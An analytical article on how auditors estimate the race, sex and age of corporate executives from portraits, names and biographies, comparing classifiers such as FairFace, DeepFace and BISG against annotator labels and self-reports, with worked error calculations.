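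$$\text{estimated age} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i \times p_i$$

If the probabilities for a portrait are 30% for age 45, 50% for 52 and 20% for 60, the estimate is 13.5 + 26 + 12 = 51.5. Averaging can produce an age to which the network assigned a low probability. A portrait with a 50% probability for 40 and a 50% probability for 64 gets an estimate of 52, although the probability for 52 is zero. If auditors only need to know whether a leader is 60 or older, adding up the probabilities for ages 60 and above would be more direct.

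An auditor can train a small classifier on embeddings from an existing image model instead of training a whole network. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on embeddings from general-purpose models and could extract gender and ethnicity with reasonably high accuracy. The image model stays unchanged, and the classifier generally needs fewer labelled faces than a full network because it has fewer weights to learn. An auditor who keeps the embeddings can also add a "Latino" category later without collecting the portraits again. However, the embeddings still contain information about race after the photographs are deleted, which is a privacy risk.

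### FairFace and DeepFace

Much of the recent research uses two free programs, FairFace and DeepFace. FairFace comes from the dataset of the same name, introduced by Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), and sorts faces into seven race groups, two sexes and nine age bands. DeepFace is a more general toolkit that predicts race, sex and an exact age. Kärkkäinen and Joo noted that most commercial providers had stopped offering race classification by 2019, which helps explain why researchers rely on free tools.

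The accuracy figures that developers publish for the two programs are hard to compare because they come from different test pictures. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite an accuracy for sex of 97.4% for DeepFace and 94% for FairFace. When *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the programs on the same 739 standardised portraits, FairFace was right about sex for 97.0% and DeepFace for 81.5%. FairFace was also at least ten percentage points more accurate on race.

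Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran FairFace and DeepFace on 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. FairFace labelled between 57% and 61% of the faces male, and DeepFace more than 70%. Both labelled between 50% and 60% White, but FairFace labelled more faces Middle Eastern and DeepFace labelled more Asian. The choice of program alone can therefore change the apparent share of men by about ten percentage points. Nobody knows the true figures for these pictures, so the comparison can't show which program was closer.

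### Asking a general-purpose model

An auditor in 2026 could skip the specialised classifier and ask a vision-language model (which takes pictures and text as input and produces text) for the race, sex and age of the person in the portrait. In *Melange* (2026), seven such models averaged 99.7% accuracy on gender, 98.7% on age and 93.8% on race, but on synthetic pictures made to display particular attributes. Real executives' faces are often more ambiguous, and retouching makes their ages harder to judge.

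Tests on real faces have gone less well. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) used FairFace pictures to test six models of a newer type, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it word by word. Accuracy on underrepresented racial groups was close to zero. The models also had gender biases, whose direction depended on the model family. Switching families could therefore turn an overcount of women into an undercount.

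*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports that a more conventional model labelled 83% of faces with the right race, including 90% of Black faces and 84% of White ones. But it correctly labelled only 62% of the faces in a combined Latino and Middle Eastern group, and only 32% of the faces it put in that group belonged there. An audit using these labels could report many Latino or Middle Eastern leaders and be wrong about most of them. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would need to check this on the groups in question.

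General-purpose models can also refuse to answer. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models refused to answer questions about people in pictures. Four almost always answered, but the other two often refused, and their refusals varied by group. The questions did not ask for a race label, so these rates don't carry over directly to an audit.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
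|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

A refusal is another kind of missing label. If a group of leaders were 10% Asian and 90% White, and a model refused at Qwen2-VL's rates, Asian people would make up only 8% of the leaders it labeled. The company's total would then be wrong even if every label were correct.

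Rewording the request so that a model refuses less often may not help. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models that infer race and gender from names, and every rewording that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy. The paper separates coverage, the share of people who get a label, from accuracy, the share of those labels that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all people who are labelled correctly, so a model that labels 70% of leaders with 90% accuracy correctly labels 63% of all leaders. An audit should report both coverage and accuracy, separately for each group where possible.

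*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* gave three models the option of answering that they could not tell a person's race. To build a set of labelled examples, it kept a picture only if all three models gave the same label and that label matched a keyword in the caption. This rule removes doubtful labels, but it also removes people who don't look typical of their group, so a classifier trained on the remaining pictures would have few such people to learn from.

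### Who assigned the race categories

Most face datasets get their race labels from people who look at the pictures, and the documentation often doesn't explain how they decide. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 face databases. Fifteen had a race label on each picture, and only six of those explained how the labels were assigned. The categories varied widely. One database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", while another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian".

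FairFace is better documented than most. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the categories of the US Census Bureau. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, although many classifications treat it as an ethnicity. They also separated Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They found very few Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, so they dropped both categories. A Native American executive will therefore get one of the seven remaining labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino.

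The dataset contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo first had 7,125 randomly chosen faces labelled, and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures. They adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped using American and European ones once they had enough White faces.

Kärkkäinen and Joo had three paid online workers judge the race, sex and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three disagreed, the researchers sent the picture to three more workers and discarded it if those workers couldn't agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the pictures where its prediction differed from the label.

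This process removes many careless mistakes, but it also removes some of the most ambiguous faces. An auditor can't drop a director because three annotators disagree about her race, so accuracy on FairFace's own pictures may overstate accuracy on a board. Kärkkäinen and Joo also avoided pictures of politicians and celebrities, partly because professional photographers take them in a limited range of situations. That was sensible for a general dataset, but corporate audits use professional portraits.

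### How far four datasets agree

Khan and Fu tested whether annotators of different datasets apply the same race categories in the same way. They used FairFace, BFW, LAOFIW and RFW, which all have equivalents of the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. For each dataset, they trained the same kind of network on 80% of the images and kept the other 20% for testing. Each network learned the labeling habits of one dataset's annotators, so Khan and Fu could compare those habits by giving all four networks the same faces.

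The table shows how often each classifier's label matched the label in the dataset being tested.

| Classifier trained on | BFW faces | FairFace faces | LAOFIW faces | RFW faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

All the classifiers did far better than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four categories, so the datasets have a good deal in common. But the BFW classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% on its own dataset to 64.1% on FairFace. This may be partly because BFW's 20,000 pictures show only 800 people, which gives a network little variety to learn from.

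To test whether small datasets caused the disagreement, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a new classifier on each third. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On FairFace faces, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset had an average kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the four original classifiers. Classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset also agreed more on the other datasets' faces. The classifiers trained on thirds of LAOFIW were an exception and agreed less.

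Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets had conflicting rules for assigning race. Their result suggests that having fewer pictures was not the main cause of disagreement, but it is weaker evidence that the rules conflicted, because three parts of one dataset share the same kinds of faces and the same annotators. The differences were also modest. Whatever the cause, an auditor who switches training data may get different labels for the same board.

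The four classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62). Khan and Fu suspected that agreement was highest for Black faces because the datasets contained a narrow range of them, and they collected pictures of eight ethnic groups to investigate. If they are right, the high agreement does not mean that counts of Black leaders are the most reliable.

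| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans but not about Filipinos, and much more about Gambians than Ethiopians. Khan and Fu suggested that American pictures may dominate the datasets, and most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa. The samples are small and came from sources such as lists of public figures, festival pictures and travel photography, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gaps are large enough to worry an auditor. Different classifiers could produce different "Asian" totals for a company with several Filipino directors, but would probably agree on the total for a company with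 Korean directors.

BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu could also check whether one person's labels varied. They ran all four classifiers on every picture and calculated what share of each person's labels matched that person's most common label. Someone with 25 pictures gets 100 labels, and if 90 of them are "White", the score is 0.9.

In every racial category, many people had labels that almost always matched, while many others had labels that often conflicted. If bad pictures caused most of the disagreement, it would be spread thinly across many people. Labels were more consistent for people labelled Black than for those labelled White or South Asian. The consistency score combines variation between pictures with variation between classifiers, so it doesn't show how much a new portrait alone would change a label. But because the disagreement is concentrated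 among particular people, majority voting may only hide it.

Having people check the labels can change many of them. In her study of annual reports, Mookerjee paid online workers to judge every face her software found. They disagreed with the software about gender for 17.5% of the faces and about race for 19.5%. She looked at 50 of the disputed faces herself and sided with the workers 90% of the time, so she used their labels. But the workers saw only the pictures, so their corrections were still judgements of perceived race and gender.

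## How race labels compare with what people report about themselves

When developers report that a classifier is 95% accurate on race, they usually mean that it agreed that often with annotators who labeled the same pictures. Researchers also use "accuracy" to mean agreement with how the people in the pictures identify themselves. Suppose Elena Ruiz, the fictional finance chief, identifies as Hispanic, but three annotators judged her to be White. A program that labels her "White" would be right by the first measure and wrong by the second.

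### Accuracy without self-reports

Khan and Fu found that their FairFace classifier agreed with annotators on 85.7% of FairFace pictures. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) put FairFace's accuracy on race at 95.7%, but for 1,832 faces made by two image generators, not photographs of real people.

The researchers wanted to make groups of people in generated pictures more diverse, and they needed a program to count the results. To check the program, they asked image generators for groups of two to four people of the same race and sex, such as three Black women. They treated the requested race as the correct label for every face and dropped pictures in which a face detector found the wrong number of people.

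| Classifier | Accuracy on race | Labels outside the four categories |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% |

CLIP is a general-purpose model that matches pictures with text, so the researchers could limit it to four categories: White, Black, Asian and Indian. They left out "Middle Eastern" and "Latino" because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse those groups with others. That is sensible for counting generated faces, but an audit of corporate leadership has to include Latino executives.

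It is unclear whether the accuracy figures count labels outside the four categories as errors. If they don't, FairFace labeled only 93% of all the faces correctly, and DeepFace 81%.

Generated faces are probably also easier to label than real ones. An image generator prompted for a Black woman will tend to produce a face that most viewers would call Black, and there is no real person whose self-reported race could differ from that label. CLIP may also have had an advantage, since both generators use its text component to process the prompt. The three classifiers agreed closely, which supports using them on pictures like these, but an auditor can't assume they would agree as closely on photographs from a company's leadership page.

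### Small-business owners who stated their race

Testing labels against self-reports requires pictures of people who have also stated their race. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found such people in the records of the Paycheck Protection Program, through which American lenders issued more than $800 billion in government-backed loans to businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Borrowers could choose to state their race, and did so for about 934,000 of the 4.8 million loans that the researchers used. A version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024, but the detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

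The researchers looked for each business owner on LinkedIn. They accepted a match only if the profile listed the borrowing company and showed that the person had started there before applying for the loan. They used the DeepFace toolkit to turn each picture into an embedding, and gave the embeddings to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They had trained it on about 170,000 pictures of start-up founders whose race they had on record. It was 91% accurate on founders whose pictures they had kept out of training.

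The software's label was only preliminary. The software often mistook dark-skinned Indian people for Black people, so the team used a name classifier to screen out typically Indian names. People then reviewed every picture and consulted the owner's LinkedIn profile and other public information when the picture was not enough. The final label for each owner was either Black or non-Black.

The final label had a correlation of 0.87 with the owners' answers about whether they were Black. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always matched, and 0 would mean the label gave no information about the answer.

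This strong result reflects the whole procedure, including reviewers who had biographical clues that a face classifier never gets. Greenwald and colleagues don't report how well the random forest's labels matched self-reports before the review, so we can't tell how many mistakes the reviewers corrected. They also don't report whether the reviewers could see the owners' own answers. If the reviewers could, the correlation may be too high.

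### From a correlation to counts

Greenwald and colleagues don't print a table that compares the image-based label with the self-report, but their other figures are enough to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. Of the borrowers, 6.6% identified as Black and 7.0% had the image-based label "Black". If *p* and *q* are these two shares and *r* is the correlation, the share who are Black by both measures is

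$$pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Out of every 10,000 borrowers, 660 said they were Black. The image-based label matched for about 600 of them, or 6.0% of all borrowers, and did not match for about 60. About 100 people who had not identified as Black were also labelled Black. Sensitivity was about 90% and specificity about 99%. These figures are approximate because the shares and the correlation come from slightly different samples of borrowers.

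This is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which mentions 706 borrowers who identified as Black but whom others were unlikely to perceive as Black from their pictures, names and public profiles. The 6.6% comes from a sample with only about 2,300 people who identified as Black. If all 706 were in that sample and were labeled "non-Black", sensitivity would be about 70% and the correlation about 0.65. The 706 may come from a larger sample, or the researchers may have handled them separately, but the paper doesn't explain this.

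The borrowers with pictures were also a small and unusual group. Greenwald and colleagues could assign race from a picture for only 33,661 of the 702,080 borrowers whose race they had estimated from names, or just under 5%. Much of this loss came from their strict matching rules, which an auditor of well-known executives wouldn't need. But pictures were often missing too. In a second dataset, from the online loan marketplace Lendio, about half of the LinkedIn profiles had a valid headshot, and DeepFace could process 81% of those.

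The labels may be more accurate than they appear. When a loan record had no personal name, the team used the first officer listed in the state's business register, who may not be the person who answered the question about race. In some mismatches, the label could therefore be correct for the officer while the self-reported race belongs to someone else.

### What BISG does with a name and an address

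Greenwald and colleagues built their image-based label mainly to test BISG, the method that American regulators generally use when lenders don't record race. BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a person's surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. For race *r*, surname *s* and area *g*, the probability is

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid s)\,P(g \mid k)}$$

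Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with the surname who belong to race *r*, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of all Americans of race *r* who live in the area. The denominator sums over all the races so that the probabilities add up to 1.

According to the 2010 census, 53% of Americans named Jackson are Black. Suppose a Black executive named Jackson lives in a wealthy ZIP code that is home to one in every 100,000 Black Americans but one in every 20,000 other Americans. The second share is five times as large, so the estimated probability that he is Black, given his surname and ZIP code, is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.47 × 5), or about 18%. If he moved to a ZIP code where the two shares were reversed, the estimate would rise to 85%.

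Among the ten most common surnames of Black Americans, Jackson is the only one held mostly by Black people. The others, such as Smith and Johnson, are even less informative about race.

Greenwald and colleagues turned the probabilities into labels by random draw, so someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled "Black". The resulting labels had a correlation of 0.37 with self-reports, compared with 0.87 for the image-based label.

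The working paper's introduction gives BISG's correlation as 0.52, but the error rates later in the paper work out to 0.37. The higher figure may refer to the probabilities before the lottery added noise. In the Lendio data, BISG's correlation with the image-based label was 0.65 for the probabilities and 0.48 for the lottery labels. Whichever figure is used, the image-based label was much closer than BISG to what borrowers reported.

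BISG is likely to do especially badly on corporate leaders. Greenwald and colleagues looked at borrowers whom either BISG or the image-based measure had classified as Black. Those with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely to be Black borrowers whom BISG had missed, and those in ZIP codes with an above-median share of Black residents were 27 points less likely. Executives are often highly educated and can afford to live in expensive areas, so BISG would probably miss many Black executives.

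Company websites don't list home addresses either. With surnames alone, the correlation with self-reports fell to 0.18, and with first names and surnames together it was 0.25. An auditor who has only leaders' names should expect results closer to those figures than to BISG's. Newer methods may do better. *Imputing race* compares several of them with BISG on three dimensions of performance, using Paycheck Protection Program data.

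### How a high accuracy figure can mislead

Overall accuracy mostly reflects accuracy for the largest group. *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records* tested a version of BISG that also used voters' party registration. The overall error rate was about 15% in both Florida and North Carolina, but only about 7% of voters who identified as white were mislabeled, compared with 24.7% of non-white voters in Florida and 31.6% in North Carolina.

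The same problem can make a useless rule look better than a useful one. The table shows results per 10,000 borrowers in Greenwald and colleagues' data, including those for a rule that never assigns the label "Black". The image-based figures are the estimates derived above.

| | Image-based label | BISG, by lottery | "Nobody is Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of 660 Black borrowers | about 600 | 320 | 0 |
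| Wrongly labelled Black, of 9,340 others | about 100 | 570 | 0 |
| Accuracy | about 98% | 91% | 93% |

BISG identified almost half of the Black borrowers but was less accurate overall than the rule that identified none of them. If the random forest's 91% accuracy refers to the choice between "Black" and "non-Black", and if Black founders were as rare as Black borrowers, a program that labeled no founder Black would also have been slightly more accurate than the random forest.

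Now suppose that an auditor of construction executives claims 97% accuracy for the labels "Black" and "non-Black", and that 4% of the executives are Black. That is only one point better than the 96% for calling nobody Black. In general, if π is the share of people who are Black,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

When a group makes up 4% of executives (π = 4%), sensitivity for that group has a weight of only 4% in overall accuracy. An accuracy of 97% means 30 wrong labels among 1,000 executives, and the consequences depend on which executives are mislabeled.

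| The 30 errors | Black executives found, of 40 | Others labelled Black | Black share in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are missed Black executives | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Half are missed, half are wrongly added | 25 | 15 | 4% |
| All are wrongly added | 40 | 30 | 7% |

At the same accuracy, an audit can report a quarter of the true share or almost twice the true share. In the middle row, the total is correct even though the program missed 15 of the 40 Black executives. That might be good enough for an industry-wide figure, but a list of companies with no Black leaders would contain mistakes.

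An auditor can avoid most of this confusion by publishing, for each race, the counts behind the accuracy figure. The test sample also needs enough people from small groups. A random sample of 200 executives would include only about eight Black executives at this share, so one more mistake among them would lower the measured sensitivity by more than 12 percentage points.

### Executives coded by hand

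The problem remains when a person, rather than a classifier, assigns the labels. For *Benchmarking the racial/ethnic representation of executives in S&P 500 firms*, Bermiss, Green and Hand (2024) collected the names and photographs of 6,931 executives in the summer of 2020, mostly from company websites, to compare the executives with past graduates of leading American colleges. One of the three researchers chose a race or ethnicity for each executive after studying their photograph and name. Using a single coder keeps the judgements consistent, but leaves no second opinion to compare them with.

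Bermiss and colleagues expected this method to miss some people who were not White, so they checked part of the coding against records from Crist Kolder Associates, an executive search firm. The firm had recorded the race or ethnicity of chief executives and finance chiefs at large companies, using more than photographs and names. Where its records disagreed with the coder, the researchers looked up biographies to decide which was right. They then calculated a factor for each racial or ethnic group and multiplied their count of all executives in that group by it.

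| Group | Executives in the check | Found by the coder | Sensitivity | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 44 | 41 | 93% | 1.073 |
| Black | 11 | 10 | 91% | 1.100 |
| Hispanic | 25 | 17 | 68% | 1.345 |

The coder missed almost a third of the Hispanic executives, despite seeing both their names and their faces. Bermiss and colleagues attributed this to many Hispanic names and faces being similar to European ones.

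The factor for Hispanic executives may still be too low. Dividing 25 by 17 gives 1.47. Bermiss and colleagues reduced this because the search firm had made two errors, but the 25 already seems to exclude them. Even with the reduction, the printed counts give 1.353, not 1.345. Using 1.47 would raise the Hispanic share of executives from 2.9% to about 3.2%, or by about a tenth.

The factor for Black executives depends on only 11 people. It would have been 1.22 if the coder had missed one more of them, and 1 if the coder had missed none. No American Indian or Alaska Native executives appeared in the check, so Bermiss and colleagues could not adjust the count for that group.

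The comparison also doesn't test the labels against self-reports. The researchers counted a label as correct whenever the coder and the search firm agreed, and investigated only disagreements. If both labeled a Hispanic finance chief as White, the mistake went undetected, so the sensitivities in the table could be too high. The method corrects only for missed executives, not for White executives whom the coder placed in another group.

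The correction can make an overall total more accurate, but not an individual company's score. If the coder found no Hispanic executives at a company, multiplying by 1.345 still gives zero, even if the company has two.

Photographs helped a lot in identifying Black executives. In Bermiss and colleagues' study, List Service Direct, a company that infers race from names, labelled 0.8% of the executives Black, compared with about 3.5% when the coder used both names and photographs. This fits Greenwald and colleagues' finding that names alone are a poor guide to whether an American is Black.

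### Hispanic, multiracial and Indigenous people

Predictions based on faces and those based on surnames tend to be wrong about different groups. *Measuring descriptive representation at scale* (2025) compares ways of predicting the race and ethnicity of public officials, who, like executives, have official portraits. Image-based models improved accuracy for racial categories but had trouble telling Hispanic people from non-Hispanic White people. A method that used only surnames was especially error-prone for Black people. For Elena Ruiz, the surname would probably be a better clue to ethnicity than the portrait.

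Hispanic executives are hard to label partly because of how American forms define the categories. Bermiss and colleagues adopted the categories used in federal education statistics, which rely on two questions. People first say whether they are Hispanic or Latino, and then choose one or more races. Anyone who says they are Hispanic or Latino counts as Hispanic, whatever race they choose. Bermiss and colleagues reproduce 2019 population estimates that show how many people this rule affects.

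| Race, for people with one race | People in the US (millions) | Share who are Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| White | 250.5 | 21% |
| Black | 44.1 | 7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 4.2 | 42% |
| Asian | 19.5 | 3% |

About 88% of Hispanic people in these estimates are White by race. If Ruiz is one of them, the label "White" is correct for the second question but wrong under the rule that counts her as Hispanic. More training on faces cannot resolve this, because both answers apply to the same face. An auditor has to decide which question to use for the label, then compare the label with self-reports on that question.

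The rule matters even more for Indigenous people, reducing the number of American Indians and Alaska Natives from 4.2 million to 2.4 million, before allowing for people who report more than one race. Bermiss and colleagues put the group's share of S&P 500 executives at 0.01%, or about one person out of 6,931. The true number may be very small, but a coder relying on faces and names could easily miss several people.

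Labels are also hard to compare with self-reports for multiracial people, because a typical classifier gives each person only one race. In the same estimates, about 7.3 million non-Hispanic Americans, or 2.2% of the population, reported two or more races. If a director reports being both Black and White, a scoring rule could accept only "Black" as a match, either label, or neither. In their population figures, Bermiss and colleagues divided multiracial people equally among the races they had reported, but each executive got a single race.

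Mismatches also occur when officials have more than a photograph. Researchers linked American criminal justice records to Census Bureau data, most of which came from people themselves or their families. The two sources gave different races or ethnicities for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. The justice records matched poorly mainly for people whom the Census Bureau data identified as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native. Prison staff can see and talk to inmates, so sharper photographs alone are unlikely to solve the problem for executives.

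### Whether perceived race is the better measure

Perceived race may be more relevant than self-reported race to discrimination based on appearance, so Greenwald and colleagues don't regard every mismatch between a race label and a self-report as an error. A director who identifies as Black but whom colleagues see as White may escape some of the discrimination that a darker-skinned director faces, and classifying both as Black would hide that difference.

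Greenwald and colleagues also found that the gap in loan approvals between Black and other applicants looked wider with the image-based label than with BISG, which infers race from surnames and addresses. This shows that the image-based label did better than BISG, but it is weak evidence for preferring perceived race to self-identified race. The approval data contained no self-reports, and many of the lenders may never have seen the applicants' faces because the applications came through an online marketplace.

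The argument for using perceived race is weaker when the label comes from a classifier, because the classifier reproduces the perceptions of annotators looking at photographs of strangers. A board choosing a finance chief meets the candidates, hears them speak and reads their CVs, and some members may have known them for years, so it could easily perceive a candidate's race differently.

Some discrimination doesn't involve a face. In a common type of experiment, researchers send out applications that differ only in first names suggesting different races, and compare the responses. Greenwald and colleagues describe these experiments as the most rigorous evidence of racial discrimination in the social sciences. If an employer rejects Ruiz's application because of her surname, a "White" label based on her portrait matches neither how she identifies nor how that employer perceived her.

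Perceived race also makes comparisons with official statistics difficult, since most of those come from self-reports. Suppose 10% of a company's executives and 10% of its workforce identify as Hispanic. If an auditor has the same 68% sensitivity as Bermiss and colleagues' coder, and labels no non-Hispanic executives as Hispanic, the audit will report that 6.8% of executives are Hispanic. The company will appear to have a shortage of Hispanic leaders only because the audit used perceived ethnicity for the executives and self-identified ethnicity for the workforce.

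An auditor who wants to measure perceived race could test whether the classifier does so. Recruiters and directors could classify a sample of candidates from the material they normally see, including names and CVs, and the candidates could report how other people usually classify them. If the classifier closely matched these answers, its labels would be useful for studying discrimination even where they contradicted how candidates identify themselves.

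## How sex and age labels compare with records

Sex and age labels are easier to check than race labels because most company biographies refer to people as "he" or "she", and a date of birth gives their age. An auditor who has these records may not need a classifier for sex or age.

### Official portraits of parliamentarians

The best-known test of sex classifiers, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), used pictures much like those on a company's leadership page: official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose countries that had many women in parliament and together covered a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers grouped types 1 to 3 as "lighter" and 4 to 6 as "darker". They based the correct answer for sex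 on each person's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and photograph.

In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows how often each classifier got the sex wrong.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
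| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ was 90% accurate overall but labelled about a third of the darker-skinned women male. (Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. Their figures fit the overall accuracy of all three classifiers only if it is the share of women or men who got the wrong label, so two row headings in their results have probably changed places.)

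Women held 44.6% of the seats in this collection. The error rates imply that Microsoft's classifier would have put their share at about 41%, IBM's at 39% and Face++'s at 35%. The network in the 2017 study of executives mostly made the opposite mistake, counting too many women. An auditor therefore can't assume that sex classifiers err in a particular direction, even on official portraits.

Picture quality clearly wasn't the only cause of the errors. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else, though the perfect score for lighter-skinned women is weak evidence because there were only about 27 of them. Skin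 colour may not have been the direct cause. The researchers suggested that the training data might have contained too few people with similar facial proportions or similar ways of presenting themselves as women or men.

These are results for products from 2017, and some newer programs do much better on standardised portraits, including FairFace but not DeepFace.

High scores on older test collections, such as later models' 96.5% on Adience, may hide a high error rate for darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru rated the skin type of 2,194 people in Adience and found that 86.2% were lighter-skinned. If the same share of the pictures show lighter-skinned people, a program could score 96.5% while mislabeling a quarter of the pictures of darker-skinned people and making no other mistakes.

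### Members of Congress

*Diagnosing Gender Bias In Image Recognition Systems (Research Summary)* (Than, 2021) describes a 2020 study in which Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues gave pictures of members of the US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a selection of descriptive labels for each picture. The service correctly identified 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women in official portraits, but 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women in pictures the same politicians had posted on Twitter.

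Than doesn't explain exactly what counted as a correct identification. But human coders generally agreed with the labels the service returned, so most of the failures were probably missing labels rather than wrong ones. Missing labels still distort a count. Suppose 25 of 100 leaders are women and an auditor counts only the people the service identifies. At these rates, women would make up about 23% of the people identified from official portraits and only 16% of those identified from Twitter pictures. Auditors therefore have good reason to avoid social media pictures when a company portrait is available.

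The service also gave women about three times as many labels for physical traits as it gave men, and gave men about one and a half times as many labels for occupations as it gave women. It gave men labels such as "businessperson" and labelled some congresswomen "girl". Schwemmer and colleagues found similar biases in services from Amazon and Microsoft. An auditor who used the label "businessperson" to find likely executives in an annual report's photographs would therefore start with too few women, even before a program labelled anyone's sex.

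### Equal training, unequal errors

Training a classifier on equal numbers of women and men doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for both. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* describes an experiment with more than 2,000 models. The researchers made eight training sets of the same size, one from each of seven collections of face pictures and one from a mixture of all seven. Half the pictures in every set showed women.

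Models trained on the mixture of seven collections classified 87% of the test pictures correctly, while those trained on a single collection classified between 74% and 82% correctly. The mixture had an advantage because the test pictures came from the same seven collections. A classifier trained on holiday snapshots doesn't have that advantage when an auditor uses it on corporate portraits.

Six of the eight kinds of model were better at recognising men, and two were substantially better at recognising women. Pew Research Center describes a model with 76% accuracy that correctly labels 93% of men but only 60% of women. On a leadership team that is 25% female, the same model would be about 85% accurate but would still mislabel 40% of the women.

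The researchers also covered parts of the faces to test which ones affected a model's prediction. An auditor could do the same with a sample of executive portraits. If covering the hair often changed the label, the program would be relying on hairstyles, and women with short hair would be at particular risk of being counted as men.

### Non-binary and transgender leaders

A classifier with only two sex labels has no correct label for non-binary people, and better training can't fix that. Suppose a board has five women, six men and one non-binary director. The program will count that director as a man or a woman, depending on how they look in the portrait. It will therefore report that the board is 42% or 50% women and has no non-binary directors.

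The error rate for transgender women and men isn't fixed in this way, because a label based on appearance may match their gender. An old portrait makes a mismatch more likely. If a director transitioned after the photograph was taken, the company may have corrected the name and pronouns in her biography while an image search still returns the old picture.

*Gender Shades* can't provide an error rate for transgender people because its labels record whether the researchers perceived each parliamentarian as a woman or a man. Measuring that rate requires portraits of people who have stated their own gender. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that none of the three companies had documented whether its product was meant to classify gender identity or biological sex.

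### Reading the biography instead

For most executives, the pronoun in a company biography is better evidence of sex than a face photograph. The biography was written by someone at the company about a known person, and the executive has often had a chance to correct it. It can also use "they", while a two-label classifier has no equivalent option. Buolamwini and Gebru relied on names and titles to check the classifiers they tested, so an auditor who has the same information gains little by replacing it with a classifier's guess.

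Reading biographies is slower than running a face classifier, but there are few enough executives to make it practical. Bermiss and colleagues recorded the sex of 7,246 executives at S&P 500 companies without a face classifier, and 24% were women. A simple search for "he", "she" and "they" could classify most English biographies.

Pronouns are less useful in languages such as Finnish and Turkish, which use the same word for "he" and "she", so the pronoun in a machine translation into English may be a guess. Some leadership pages give only a name and a job title. A classifier could fill those gaps, provided the auditor reported separately how many labels came from faces.

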